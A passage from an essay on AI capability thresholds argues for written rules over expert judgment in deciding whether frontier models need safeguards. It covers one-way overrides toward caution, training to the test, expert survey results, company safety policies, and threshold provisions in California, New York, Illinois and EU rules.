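The biologists may well be right, but they made their argument after learning that the model was one mark short, and it benefited their employer. If the rule allowed overrides only toward caution, the safeguards would stay in place. The developer could rewrite the fifth cue for the next model, or repeat that part of the test with ordinary users and change the verdict if the new evidence supports it.

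The two kinds of override also have very different consequences. Suppose that reviewers make five overrides in each direction over several years, and that a miss is again 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Five overrides | Correct | Loss avoided | Loss added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "not reached" to "reached" | 1 | 19 | 4 | 15 saved |
| From "reached" to "not reached" | 4 | 4 | 19 | 15 lost |

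The reviewers' overrides toward caution reduced the developer's total loss by 15, even though four out of five were wrong. Their overrides away from caution increased it by 15, even though four out of five were right. At this ratio, an override toward caution needs to be right only 5 percent of the time to break even, while one away from caution needs to be right 95 percent of the time, far more often than the experienced clinicians in the brain dysfunction study were.

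A drawback of one-way overrides is that a nervous reviewer could restrict every model, and nobody could lift the restrictions without new evidence. The requirement to state a specific fact reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### Objections to rules

A developer that knows the rule may train to the test. For example, it could remove only the topics that the test covers from the training data and leave related dangerous knowledge in place. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and the experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* mostly agreed that this applies to AI thresholds. One answer is to keep the questions private and replace some of them regularly. Goldfarb and colleagues don't publish their test questions, and they aim to keep about 65 percent of them from one round to the next so that they can compare scores over time.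 For a danger test, this works only if somebody outside the developer holds the questions.

Cut-offs also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms may produce dangerous models with less computing than people once thought necessary, so a fixed compute threshold can miss more of them each year. Every cut-off should therefore have an expiry date, after which a result below it would no longer earn a safety mark until someone had reviewed the test. Any new cut-off should apply from the next model onward, because a company that revises it while a model is waiting for release can choose a number that the model will pass.

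Another complaint is that a numerical rule looks more precise than it is. Opus 4.6's score of 0.613 against a cut-off of 0.6 is a good example, since a difference that small could easily be noise. But a rule doesn't have to use fine distinctions. Jung and colleagues treat the simplification of a formula as if it added random noise to the scores. If the full formula's discrimination is A, and the variance of the noise is γ times the variance of the scores within each group, the simple version's discrimination is

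Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the result assumes that both the scores and the noise are normally distributed. If A is .90, discrimination falls only to .87 when γ is .25, and to .82 when the noise is as large as the variation in the scores. A developer can therefore report "three marks out of five" without losing much accuracy. However, the formula measures only how well a score ranks cases, so it can't be used to check whether the cut-off is in the right place.

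People who want to use the models for legitimate work may object most to needless restrictions. If a developer acts at 5 percent, then of 20 models that each have that chance of being dangerous, it will restrict about 19 needlessly. This follows from judging a miss to be 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, so anyone who finds that too many would need to argue for a different ratio. The developer can also reduce the burden by giving each safeguard its own action point. Suppose that needless monitoring does 0.1 units of harm and a needless delay in release does 5, and that either safeguard would prevent the same loss of 19. Monitoring is then worthwhile from a probability of about 0.5 percent, but a delay only from about 21 percent. Less burdensome safeguards can therefore start at an alert level, long before the more burdensome ones.

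The hardest objection to answer is that a rule still depends on judgment, because somebody chose the cues. In the fictional case, a developer would have cleared the model if it had replaced the outside specialists' attempt with an easier exercise. With a rule, though, the developer at least chooses the cues before anyone knows which choice will help the company.

The developer can also check how much the verdict depends on the weights. The fictional model needed four marks out of five, or 80 points if the developer divides 100 points equally among the cues. If every possible division of the 100 points is equally likely, the model falls short of 80 in about 82 percent of cases, so the verdict depends only moderately on the weights. Experts still have to look for dangers that none of the five cues covers, because calculations like this can't reveal them.

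### What experts and lawmakers prefer

The survey is the best available evidence of what specialists think about thresholds. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
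| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Limits of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

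The experts supported outside verification much more strongly than quantitative thresholds. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative. Their average response to a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above the threshold, was zero, but that question concerned risk thresholds, which require estimates of probability and harm. They hesitated mainly because current ways of estimating risk are unreliable, so they wouldn't necessarily reject a strict rule based on test results.

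In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, respondents from private companies were more skeptical of some mechanical rules than other respondents were. Their average score for using compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny was −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. The paper acknowledges that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they are.

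According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve policies that companies had published included capability thresholds. The policies of xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while understanding of AI risk was still developing.

Lawmakers have used mechanical rules mainly to decide whom a law covers. California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. California's heavier duties apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance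 Frameworks* (2026). Anyone with the figures can apply these rules without judging whether a model is dangerous. This use of compute fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that compute is at best a first filter. A recent federal order on voluntary oversight instead lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing makes a model "frontier".

Once a model is covered, the laws leave most of the determination to its developer. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but doesn't set the thresholds itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. As METR quotes it, companies that sign must define levels of risk that "are measurable", including at least one that their model hasn't reached, so they have to add a new level once a model passes the highest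 existing one. Illinois requires yearly audits by independent outsiders.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind California's law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own ways of managing risk and gives the state the means to check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' published frameworks must be.

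That choice could determine how much the state can check. If a framework specifies the cues, the cut-off, the treatment of saturated tests and the permitted overrides, an official with the test results can work out what the verdict should have been. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a materially false statement about compliance, and it is much easier to prove a statement false when there is a written rule to check it against. If the framework only requires experts to weigh the evidence, the official can confirm that they met and what they read, but not whether their conclusion followed from it.
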